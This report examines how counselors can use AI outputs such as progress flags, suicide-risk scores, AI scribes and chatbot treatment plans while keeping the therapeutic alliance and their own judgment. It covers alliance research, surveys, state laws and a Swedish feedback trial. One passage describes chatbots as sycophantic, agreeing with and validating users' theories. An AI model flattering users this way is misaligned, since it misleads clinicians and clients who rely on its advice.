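# When counselors can use AI-derived information without harming the therapeutic alliance or giving up professional judgment

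## AI-derived information, the therapeutic alliance and professional judgment

AI-derived information, or output, is any information about a client or a course of therapy that a counselor gets from an artificial intelligence (AI) tool. It may be a score, a warning, a session summary or a paragraph of suggestions. "Counselor" here means any licensed professional who provides counseling or psychotherapy. This report covers only tools that inform a human who conducts the therapy, so it excludes chatbots that treat clients on their own.

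Suppose a woman has seen a counselor for depression five times. Before each session she fills in a questionnaire about her symptoms and daily life, and software compares her scores with those of earlier clients who started out about equally distressed. Before the sixth session the software marks her as likely to get worse. This surprises the counselor, because the woman comes on time, does the exercises they agree on, and last week spoke about her father for the first time.

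The warning and his impression could both be accurate. A client who begins to talk about painful memories may feel worse for some weeks even though the treatment is working. Or she may be doing the exercises to please him while her life outside the sessions gets much worse, which he could miss in a friendly session but a questionnaire could detect. So he has to decide whether to act on the warning. He also has to consider how it could affect their relationship. Hearing that a computer predicts she will deteriorate could frighten her, but if he says nothing and she learns of the warning later, she may think he hid it from her. If he sets the warning aside and she gets worse, it matters whether the decision was his to make and who is responsible for it.

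### Where the information comes from

These questions apply to several very different tools. The table groups their outputs by data source because how a counselor can reasonably use an output depends heavily on the data used to produce it.

| Kind of information | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Progress predictions | The client's regular questionnaire scores, set against the scores of earlier clients | An expected course of improvement, and a flag when the client is "not on track", meaning worse off than the model expects for similar clients |
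| Treatment recommendations | Intake data such as diagnosis, symptom scores, age and past treatment, with the results of earlier clients | A ranking of treatments or techniques, or an estimate of how this client would fare under each |
| Suicide-risk scores | Health records (diagnoses, medication, hospital visits, past attempts), sometimes with questionnaire answers | A probability or risk band for suicidal behavior within a stated period |
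| Session feedback | A recording or transcript of the session | Ratings of the counselor's technique, such as the share of open questions, or of the conversation itself |
| AI-scribe notes with suggested next steps | Live audio or a recording of the session | A draft clinical note, to which some products add a proposed plan |
| Answers from a general chatbot | Whatever the counselor types about the case | Free text: an explanation of the client's difficulties, a plan, a worksheet |
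| Chatbot advice the client brings | Whatever the client typed at home, which the counselor usually has not seen | A screenshot or a retold version of a diagnosis, an explanation or a piece of advice |

A progress flag or a risk score forecasts a specific event. Researchers can follow clients and count how often the forecast came true, so the tool can have a known error rate, even if a particular vendor has never published one. An answer from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is harder to check. It comes from a large language model, a program that composes text by predicting likely continuations, and has no error rate for clients like the one the counselor described. The answer also depends entirely on his description, so if he thought the drinking was unimportant and left it out, the chatbot's plan will not address it.

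*From Alliance to Nexus* (Cadena, Walther and Brünahl, 2026) describes current chatbots as sycophantic, meaning that they validate and agree with the user and avoid confrontation. The paper's concern is clients who confide in a chatbot, but the same tendency would affect a counselor who types in a theory about a case and asks for an opinion, and the chatbot may only restate the theory in better prose.

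An AI scribe is software that records or transcribes a session and drafts the clinical note. The note combines an account of what the client said with inferences, such as a proposal for exposure exercises next week. The counselor can check the account against their memory of the session, but that memory cannot confirm the inferences.

### What the alliance is and how researchers measure it

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between client and counselor. The usual definition, which the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed in the 1970s, divides it into agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and the bond between the two people. For the depressed client above, the goal might be to return to work, the tasks might include keeping a daily record of her thoughts, and the bond is her sense that the counselor respects her and is on her side.

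A client can seem to agree with a counselor while having doubts about the work. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes an exchange from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety. The client first defers to the therapist as the expert who will show him the best way. Moments later he calls the thought diary they had agreed on "damned silly stuff", and it emerges that he is afraid of where an honest look at himself might lead. He is also unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. A counselor who mistook his initial deference for agreement on tasks would probably have reported that therapy was going well.

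Researchers mostly measure the alliance with questionnaires. Clients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other" or "We agree on what is important for me to work on." Counselors can fill in a parallel form, and trained observers can rate recordings. The most common instrument is the Working Alliance Inventory, which follows Bordin's three parts. Its items were used in 69 percent of the newer articles that Flückiger and colleagues collected. But they counted 39 different measures in all, and even the well-established ones share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may be measuring somewhat different things.

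Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents* that when a client fills in the form only once, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a good alliance, a habit of giving high marks or a wish to be polite. Trained observers avoid much of this problem but cost more, and because they see only outward behavior, they may miss what the client and therapist feel. Software that scores the relationship from a recording would have the same limitation.

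### How strongly the alliance goes with outcome

Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was .278 (95 percent confidence interval .256 to .299), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was negative in only 2 percent of the samples. Earlier syntheses had found correlations between .21 and .29, and the correlation across 23 studies of Internet-based therapy was .275.

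This is still the broadest estimate. In 2025, Martins and colleagues called it the latest meta-analysis, and the newer syntheses are narrower. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) covers therapy by video or telephone, and *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) covers 40 samples of online treatment.

Squaring .278 gives about .08, so differences in alliance account statistically for about 8 percent of the differences in outcome between clients. Put another way, if alliance and outcome both follow bell curves, a client whose alliance is above the median has about a 59 percent chance of a better-than-median outcome, against 41 percent for a client below it. A gap of that size, found across treatment approaches, countries and ways of measuring, is a reason to be careful with anything that might weaken the relationship,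 because the harm could cancel out a tool's modest benefit.

All this assumes that the alliance helps to produce the outcome, which a correlation cannot establish. Clients who are already improving may like their counselors better as a result. Some clients arrive with more trust and better prospects, and would have scored well on both alliance and outcome with any counselor. When the same client rates both the alliance and the symptoms, response habits can also inflate the correlation. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re, et al., 2020) addresses the debate over whether the alliance is merely a by-product of what clients bring with them or of other parts of treatment.

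Studies that follow the same client from session to session give better evidence on whether the alliance itself helps, since a trusting temperament cannot explain why one person's ratings go up and down. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* summarizes a meta-analysis of such studies. Over the first seven sessions, the same client tended to have fewer symptoms when the alliance was better, and each appeared to influence the other. Something else that changed in those weeks, such as a new job, could still have affected both. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also treat somewhat more successfully, though they may be better at other things too.

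The alliance probably contributes to outcome, but the .278 figure does not show by how much, so it does not imply that a tool that lowers alliance ratings by a given amount will worsen outcomes by a matching amount. Martins and colleagues note an ongoing dispute over whether the alliance helps directly or mainly by allowing the techniques to work, but the precaution for a counselor is much the same either way. Not every awkward moment damages the alliance. Cadena and colleagues stress that a good alliance is not permanent harmony, and that a rupture, a temporary deterioration in the relationship, can even strengthen it once repaired.

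Bordin's definition also shows which parts of the relationship AI-derived information is likely to affect. A recording device in the room first affects the bond, because the client must trust that her words will be handled properly. A treatment recommendation affects the agreement on tasks. If the counselor in the opening case had responded to the warning by switching methods without talking to his client, he would have broken that agreement, even if the new method was sound.

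### What professional judgment means

Counselors exercise professional judgment when they weigh evidence, context and the client's wishes, and remain answerable for the result. The evidence includes the warning about the depressed client, her questionnaire answers, which the counselor can read item by item, and his observations in the room. The context includes whatever the software had no data on, perhaps that she filled in the form on the anniversary of a death. Her wishes matter because the goals are hers, and she may prefer to keep talking about her father even if it means some bad weeks.

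Judgment under this definition is different from a hunch. A counselor who dismisses the warning because last week's session felt good has not weighed the evidence, and neither has one who changes the treatment because the screen was red. Following the output can be good judgment, and so can overriding it, which means deciding against it after considering it. In either case, the counselor should be able to explain the decision to the client and to a supervisor, and he cannot pass responsibility for it to the software.

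Practitioners seem to guard this role. Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 US psychotherapists. According to the summary in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026), the therapists trusted text-generating AI with low-stakes work such as documentation and brainstorming, but withdrew that trust when the AI threatened their control or clinical judgment.

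### How many counselors use AI, and for what

In the American Psychological Association's 2025 practitioner survey, 56 percent of psychologists had used AI tools in their work at least once in the past year, up from 29 percent in 2024. PsyPost's *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* reports that the association invited 30,000 psychologists, chosen at random from more than 126,000 who were licensed, and 1,742 completed the survey. Random invitations are better than an open link, but fewer than 6 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covered only psychologists with doctorates, which leaves out many counselors.

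Findings from other professions and on other questions are more mixed. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice, and clinical notes are the most common use among those who do. Four in five worried that mental health professionals lack adequate training in it. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) drew on more than 770 counselors, who accepted AI as a supplement to therapy in some situations but rejected it as a replacement for the therapist. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), based on 528 psychologists, reports that 13.3 percent of active users had entered protected health information into an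 AI tool.

The fullest account of what practitioners do with generative AI comes from Blease and colleagues, who surveyed 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026. Of these, 418 (54.6 percent) had deliberately used it in their psychotherapy practice, and 85 percent of the users had turned to ChatGPT, a general chatbot, where tools built for health care exist. The users reported these purposes, and could name several:

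| Purpose | Share of the 418 users |
|---|---|
| Treatment planning | 41.9% |
| Administrative tasks | 41.4% |
| Educational materials for clients | 39.7% |
| Reflective practice or supervision | 32.5% |
| Session notes | 30.6% |
| Reviewing and summarizing earlier notes | 17.2% |

So planning a client's treatment, the most consequential use, was at least as common as paperwork. It is unclear how consequential this use was in practice, because Blease and colleagues did not ask whether users checked the outputs, what client information they typed in, or how often they used the tool. Four in five of all respondents had received no professional training on AI in the past year.

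Blease and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through professional associations, mailing lists and personal contacts. More than half of the respondents worked in Germany, and 98 percent worked in high-income countries. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to take part. The 54.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the profession, and its closeness to the American figure of 56 percent may be a coincidence. The survey also covered only deliberate use of generative AI, so it did not measure how many counselors receive progress flags or suicide-risk scores.

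The same survey included an optional open question, and 354 respondents gave substantive answers. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, found the answers fairly consistent. Respondents welcomed AI for documentation and educational materials, and a smaller group welcomed it for reflecting on anonymized cases. They had marked reservations about using it in direct therapeutic work, where they believed healing comes from the relationship between two people. Some also feared that routine use would erode their own skill.

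That line between documentation and therapy doesn't fit well with the reported behavior. Treatment planning was the most common use, yet hardly anyone mentioned it in the comments. Blease and colleagues suggest that it may feel professionally borderline and so be harder to admit. The comments came from a self-selected group answering one broad question, and the people who objected to AI in therapy may not be the ones who plan treatments with it. Still, the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a plan drafted by a chatbot reaches the client as a task in the next session, even if the counselor regards the drafting as administrative work.

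Clients mostly ignore the line anyway. EMARKETER's *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions* reports another American Psychological Association survey, from 2026, of more than 1,200 psychologists. Seventy-seven percent said that patients had talked in sessions about using AI for mental health support. Thirty-nine percent had such conversations with patients who had used it to diagnose themselves, and 33 percent knew of patients who used it to assist with their formal treatment. These figures do not show how many clients do this, because a psychologist is counted even if only one patient in a caseload of forty does. But a counselor who has never used a chatbot may well have to respond to information a client got from one.

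## What law and professional codes require before a tool is used

In the United States, states license counselors and make most of the law on AI in psychotherapy. Illinois and Nevada passed restrictions in 2025. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). These laws mainly target chatbots that offer therapy to the public, but some also limit what a licensed counselor may do with AI. They differ enough that the warning about the depressed client would be lawful in Colorado, probably lawful in Illinois and doubtful in Nevada.

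### The Illinois Act

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces it. The Act leaves licensed counselors considerable freedom to use AI, although the headline of IDFPR's press release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), suggests a general ban. It covers psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists and several other groups, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, and therefore psychiatrists.

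The Act divides the work involved in therapy into three categories. Administrative support covers tasks such as scheduling, billing and drafting logistical messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support covers other tasks that help deliver therapy but involve no therapeutic communication, such as keeping therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data to track clients' progress, or finding referrals. Therapeutic communication is any exchange in a professional setting meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health, including offering reassurance and working out treatment goals with the client.

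A counselor may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, provided that they keep full responsibility for all interactions, outputs and data use. They may not allow AI to do any of the following:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. carry on therapeutic communication with a client itself;
3. generate treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the counselor has not reviewed and approved;
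4. detect emotions or mental states.

The exception for outputs that a professional reviews and approves applies only to recommendations and plans. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* points out that the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception.

The consent rule applies only when a counselor uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The counselor must then tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must agree in writing and can withdraw that agreement later. Consent is not valid if the client merely accepted broad terms of use that mention AI among other matters, closed a pop-up window, or was deceived into agreeing. A clinic therefore cannot rely on a sentence about "digital tools" in its general intake form.

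In a January comparison of other states' laws, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarized the Illinois Act as requiring consent for supplementary support in general, but the Act requires it only when sessions are recorded or transcribed. The board also described a Pennsylvania proposal, House Bill 1993, which uses almost the same definitions but would require disclosure and consent for all supplementary support. The Pennsylvania bill would therefore require consent for a progress prediction based only on questionnaires, while the Illinois Act does not.

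The department can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The amount depends on the degree of harm and the circumstances, and the violator has 60 days to pay.

### Which outputs a counselor in Illinois can still receive

The clearest case is treatment recommendations, where software may rank therapies for a new client or draft a plan if the counselor reviews and approves the result before it becomes part of the treatment. The same condition applies to a plan from ChatGPT. But the Act also requires counselors to keep records and communications confidential, so a counselor who types an identifiable client's story into a public chatbot may break the law before the chatbot produces a plan.

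AI scribes are lawful with written consent, because the Act lists therapy notes as supplementary support. A scribe that notes a client's statement, "I've been anxious all week", is only recording her words. But if the software infers from her voice that she "appeared anxious" and adds this to the draft, it has arguably detected an emotion. Correcting the sentence afterwards doesn't undo this, because the ban covers the detection itself, so the safer course is to switch such a feature off or choose a product without it.

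The Act also seems to allow some kinds of session feedback and ban others. A count of the counselor's open questions describes the counselor's technique, so it seems to fit supplementary support, again with written consent for the recording. A minute-by-minute graph of the client's distress seems to fall under the ban. Software that rates the alliance from a transcript is harder to classify, since it has to estimate whether the client feels respected or agrees with the plan. The Act defines neither "detect" nor "mental states", so much depends on how the department interprets them.

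It is unclear whether the Act allows progress flags, for two reasons. First, its example of supplementary support refers to *anonymized* data, but a flag is useful only if the counselor knows which client it is about. A vendor could process the scores under a code number that the counselor can match to a name, but it is unclear whether that would count as anonymized. But the list of examples is open-ended, so analysis of identifiable scores can still qualify as supplementary support. Second, predicting that a depressed client will get worse might count as "detecting" her mental state. A sensible reading is that it does not, because she reported her own symptoms and the software only compared her total score with an expected course. A voice tool that infers depression she never mentioned is much closer to what the Act bans.

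Whether a suicide-risk score is lawful to use depends on what the model estimates. A probability that someone will attempt suicide within 90 days is a forecast of behavior, while a label such as "currently suicidal" is a claim about a mental state. Vendors can easily present the same calculation either way, so the distinction is an unreliable test of whether a tool is lawful. A counselor would do well to get written advice from the department or a lawyer before relying on either.

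The Act does not prevent a counselor from reading a screenshot of chatbot advice that a client brings to a session. It restricts what the counselor uses or allows, and the client consulted the chatbot on her own. Telling her to continue the therapy with the chatbot between sessions would be riskier, because the counselor could then be allowing AI to conduct therapeutic communication.

### Stricter and looser laws in other states

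Since July 1, 2025, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has prohibited providers of mental health care from using AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative support such as scheduling, managing records, billing, analyzing data for operational purposes, and organizing files or notes about individual sessions. For billing and session notes, the provider must independently review the accuracy of the software's output. Unlike the Illinois Act, the Nevada law covers psychiatrists and trainees, and a violation is unprofessional conduct that can lead to discipline by the licensing board. The law does not require the client's consent.

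A progress flag does not fit easily among those examples because it analyzes data, but for a clinical purpose. The list is not exhaustive, and one could argue that a counselor who only reads a flag is not using AI in care given "directly" to a patient, but a cautious counselor would not want to test that argument before a licensing board. The state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada, takes a more permissive view. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* includes therapy notes and "Research or Idea Generation" among the permitted administrative uses. General research about a disorder may well qualify, but ideas for treating a particular patient look like clinical work, and the association's opinion does not bind the boards that enforce the law.

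Nevada also prohibits public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. Those employees may use AI themselves under a policy that the state's Department of Education must develop, and the policy must include a way to examine the tools' accuracy and efficacy. Most of these laws require a professional to look at an output but do not require anyone to find out how often such outputs are right.

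Colorado allows more than Illinois. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect on August 12, 2026, follows much of the Illinois structure but omits the word "anonymized" from the example about tracking progress. It also lists mood ratings, intake questionnaires and sleep tracking as supplementary support. The counselor in the opening case could therefore receive his flag if he takes responsibility for reviewing it. Colorado has no specific ban on detecting emotions, and it permits recommendations and treatment plans if the counselor reviews and approves them. It allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only when the client, the counselor and the AI system interact in real time, so a counselor can't meet the requirement by reading the conversation afterwards.

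Colorado requires counselors to get written consent before using AI to record or transcribe sessions. Unlike Illinois, it also bars them from denying therapy to a client who refuses or later withdraws consent. One consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. If a clinic introduces an AI scribe and later adds a feature that rates the client's engagement, the original consent probably no longer suffices. Counselors must also give every client written information at first contact about the law's restrictions on AI in psychotherapy.

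The Colorado law has a wide exemption for tools used for purposes such as journaling, progress tracking, safety planning and session summaries, if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Read literally, the exemption could release an AI scribe from the consent rule merely because it writes summaries and carries a disclaimer. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, and a counselor loses very little by obtaining consent anyway.

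From January 1, 2027, Rhode Island will be stricter than Illinois and Colorado, which forbid AI to generate a treatment plan without review. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), licensed professionals there, including psychiatrists, will need the patient's prior written consent and may not use AI to determine therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans. Nixon Peabody reads the law as prohibiting AI in treatment decision-making altogether, so it would be unwise to assume that a counselor may use an AI draft after reviewing it, although one could argue that a draft does not determine the plan until a human adopts it.

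Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on April 13, 2026. The National Law Review groups it with Colorado's law because it allows AI-generated recommendations and plans that a clinician reviews and approves. As introduced, the bill (*LD 2082*) would also have required counselors to tell clients how session data would be stored, used for training and deleted. Legislators later amended the bill, so a counselor in Maine should check whether the final law includes those duties. Counselors in any state would do well to ask vendors how they store session data, use it for training and delete it.

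Several other laws barely affect the counselor's own use of AI. Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. Vermont requires licensed humans to provide therapy but has not decided how they may use AI. The Vermont General Assembly (2026) ordered an advisory council to report on this question, with recommendations for legislation, by January 15, 2027.

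Texas Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 applies to health care practitioners in general. It allows them to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record if they review the records the AI creates and tell their patients they use it. They must disclose this whether or not anyone records a session.

### California's dispute over review

California came close to adopting a psychotherapy law similar to Colorado's. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate for Senate Bill 903. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The bill would have allowed AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans, triage and emotion detection if professionals reviewed and approved them, whereas Illinois forbids these uses outright.

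Supporters argued that the bill kept clinicians involved in care. Opponents objected that clinicians would have to sign off repeatedly on AI activity, even when it was routine. Newsom sided with the opponents, and his veto message gave the example of routine screening results that would have needed direct approval. The objection has some force, because clinicians in a clinic that screens two hundred people a week could end up approving every result without checking it, which would protect nobody. But a screening result can also determine who waits a month for an appointment, and without any review a wrong result could go unnoticed. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, has said he will reintroduce it.

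On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979. The state's counseling regulator had supported the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and puts the main duty on the organization. The California Legislature's *AB 1979* requires a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a decision support system informs care. The definition of such a system, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), includes AI that produces a prediction or recommendation to aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. Progress flags and suicide-risk scores fit this definition well.

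A clinic that required its counselors to change treatment whenever the screen showed red would be hard to defend under this law. The law is less useful to a counselor deciding whether to believe a particular flag. A companion law, Senate Bill 503, may help with that because, from the same date, it requires developers to give the organizations that use their systems documentation on intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data, performance and bias. Holland & Knight also report that Newsom vetoed a bill that would have protected workers from retaliation for relying on an output or declining to rely on it.

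### Emotion inference in the EU and the federal device test

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from the content of written text. A school counselor in the EU therefore could not use a camera system that tracks which pupils look unhappy in class. The medical exception might cover a tool for treating a particular pupil, but the Commission reads it narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of well-being.

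The EU ban on emotion recognition usually does not apply in a private therapy practice, because the client is neither at work nor at school. The AI Act classes emotion recognition there as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Illinois is stricter about emotion recognition in ordinary therapy, because its ban has no exception for medical purposes and is not limited to biometric data.

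American federal law raises a different issue, namely whether the software is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional;
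- it lets that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is close to what a counselor needs anyway. A progress tool can show the client's scores, the expected course and the point where the two diverged, so the counselor can see why the flag appeared. A suicide-risk model that combines hundreds of health record entries into one number is much harder to review, and a list of "top factors" beside the number may not explain how the model weighed them.

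But passing the test only means that the software falls outside the definition of a device, so the FDA may never have examined its performance. A counselor therefore can't infer a product's error rate from a vendor's statement that it is "FDA exempt." Even when the FDA has cleared a tool, state limits on what a licensed counselor may do still apply.

### What professional codes add

Professional codes apply even where a state has no AI law, and their most useful rules are older than current AI. The American Counseling Association's 2014 *Code of Ethics* makes counselors responsible for the scoring, interpretation and use of assessment instruments, whether they do the scoring themselves or use technology. The American Psychological Association's ethics code has the same rule for automated services, and adds that psychologists should select these services based on evidence that they are valid.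 That standard goes further than the Illinois and Colorado laws, which require review of an output but no evidence about the tool before its first use.

These standards fit a progress questionnaire with automated scoring very well, but they fit a chatbot's treatment plan less well because the chatbot is not an assessment instrument and no validity study covers the particular plan it produces. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (June 2025) advises psychologists to be open with clients about AI, check outputs for accuracy and bias, and keep the final decision. The American Counseling Association's recommendations on AI also urge counselors to explain its use to clients and treat it as an aid to their own judgment. So a counselor may have an ethical reason to tell a client about a questionnaire-based flag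 even in Illinois, where the Act does not require it.

The laws and codes hold the professional responsible, but they give much less guidance on the decision the counselor faced before the sixth session. Illinois and Colorado require him to review a recommendation before he adopts it. Neither law specifies what a review must include, how probable deterioration must be before he changes the treatment, or whether he must record his reasons. Nevada requires him to check accuracy, which he can do for a session note by comparing it with his memory, but not for a forecast, because the event has not happened yet.

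The review rules also do more to stop a counselor from accepting an AI-generated plan too readily than to stop him from dismissing a correct warning. If he ignored the flag because last week's session felt good, he would probably break no specific clause of the Illinois Act. He might still fall short of his general duty of competent care, which a court could consider later in a malpractice case. An AI statute can determine whether he may look at the flag, but what he should do next depends on how accurate it is and on the harm or burden each possible response would bring the client.

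| Use | Main condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Allowed; the counselor stays responsible, and in Nevada must check AI-generated billing information | Illinois General Assembly; Nevada Legislature |
| AI scribe that records or transcribes sessions | Written notice and written consent; in Colorado, refusal is no ground for denying therapy | Illinois General Assembly; Colorado General Assembly |
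| Progress flag from questionnaires | Allowed with review in Colorado; probably allowed in Illinois; doubtful in Nevada | Colorado General Assembly; Illinois General Assembly; Nevada Legislature |
| AI-drafted recommendation or treatment plan | Review and approval in Illinois and Colorado; AI may not determine it in Rhode Island from 2027 | Illinois General Assembly; Colorado General Assembly; Nixon Peabody |
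| Detection of a client's emotions | Barred in Illinois even with consent; barred in EU schools when based on biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Illinois General Assembly; EU AI Act |
| Decision support in a California clinic from 2027 | The clinic must take reasonable steps to preserve the provider's independent judgment | California Legislature |
| Automated scoring of an assessment | The counselor remains responsible for interpretation and use | American Counseling Association's 2014 code |

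## Telling the client about AI, and what it does to the alliance

NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, published in May 2026, describes the experience of Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Arkansas. She had been seeing the same therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned an AI scribe. Quinn asked for time to research it because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to a company's servers. Halfway through the session, she noticed that her therapist was not writing as usual and had propped up an iPad, which was recording. She froze, then kept talking. The more she thought about it afterwards, the sicker she felt, and she canceled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her. By January she had found another therapist, and she said at the outset that she did not want AI in her sessions.

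The therapist was open about the tool, but she wrongly started recording while Quinn's consent was still pending. Sanghani reports in an earlier account of the case, *‘My therapist used AI without my consent’*, that Quinn had said she needed to think before signing anything. The story is Quinn's version of events, and NPR does not quote the therapist, who may have misunderstood her. But stronger encryption or faster deletion of the audio would not have prevented the harm, because Quinn was upset that her therapist had disregarded her request. The offer to stop using the scribe did not address that either.

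Other clients have found out by accident that their therapists were using AI. Sanghani describes one whose therapist shared the wrong screen in a video session and revealed that she was asking ChatGPT what to say. Another, the photographer Brendan Keen, recognized the style of a chatbot in a message from his online therapist. She admitted she had "referred" to AI but said she had not revealed any client information. Keen still felt betrayed and worried about confidentiality. In *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, Al-Sibai retells the case of a man who discovered during a session that his therapist was typing his words into ChatGPT. A British professional body, the National Alliance of Counsellors and Psychotherapists, told Sanghani it had received complaints about therapists who used AI without properly disclosing it.

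News stories can't show how often clients mind a counselor's use of AI, because journalists hear about the cases that go badly. The stories also don't separate two possible causes of harm, since a client may dislike AI itself or may object that the counselor used it without asking. A counselor needs to know which matters more, because an honest explanation can prevent that objection but might trigger the dislike of AI.

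### A trial that varied what clients believed

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested whether believing that AI is involved weakens the alliance. The study recruited 263 adults in Sweden with social anxiety disorder for a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test their anxious thoughts and gradually face the situations they fear. Participants worked through nine modules on their own, and most also received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

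The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. Four groups received feedback, and they differed in who wrote it and who participants were told had written it. Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final semester of clinical training, wrote the human feedback. OpenAI's language models drafted the AI feedback, which a licensed psychologist reviewed before sending. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth waited nine weeks before starting.

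At the end, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Actual feedback | What participants were told | Number assigned | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| None (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| None (waiting list) | – | 43 | – |

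The four feedback groups filled in a six-item alliance questionnaire every week. Participants told that an AI wrote their feedback rated the alliance 0.65 points lower on average than those told that a human wrote it (95 percent confidence interval −2.86 to 1.57). The interval includes zero, so the trial detected no effect of the stated source. It also detected no effect of the actual source. Alliance ratings rose during treatment in all four groups.

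Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked everyone they screened to rate the treatment twice, once imagining feedback from a human and once imagining it from an AI. Seventy-four percent found the human version more credible, 14 percent the AI version, and 12 percent rated them equally. Even so, those who were later told they had AI feedback did not report a detectably worse relationship.

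The symptom results did not establish that AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback. On a social anxiety scale from 0 to 68, scores after treatment averaged 1.15 points higher (worse) with AI feedback than with human feedback (95 percent confidence interval −3.62 to 5.91). To call AI feedback non-inferior, the researchers required the whole interval to stay below 3.32 points, the largest disadvantage they were willing to treat as unimportant, but it reached 5.91. In a second analysis, the probability that AI feedback was worse by more than this margin was about 17 percent, and the probability that it was better by more than the margin was 4 percent.

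The symptom comparison is also hard to interpret because participants who received feedback did no better than those who worked alone, though all the treatment groups improved far more than the waiting list, by 13.64 points. Few people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, so the trial may have missed a benefit from feedback. But if feedback did little for anyone's symptoms, similar results for human and AI feedback would be weak evidence of how good the AI feedback was.

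### Why the trial cannot settle the question for face-to-face therapy

The researchers planned to enroll 480 people but stopped at 263, which left them with roughly a 50 to 60 percent chance of demonstrating non-inferiority even if it was true. Only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups provided final symptom scores. The analysis can compensate for missing scores only if the information the researchers had explains why people dropped out. If people who disliked AI feedback left without saying so, the results would look better than they should.

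The beliefs in the table are a more serious problem for the alliance result. People who received AI feedback but were told it came from a human gave an average rating of 34.8 on the 100-point scale, so they leaned toward thinking it came from an AI. Being told "human" instead of "AI" changed the average rating by only 20 points. Such a small change in belief may not affect the alliance, even if a firm belief would. The researchers also measured belief only at the end, when participants may have been judging partly by how well the treatment had gone.

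Hlynsson and colleagues registered the trial in April 2026, about eight months after screening began, so readers cannot use the registry to confirm that they fixed their analysis before they had data. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, had received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models the trial used. Both facts are reasons to want a replication by another team, though neither shows that the results are wrong.

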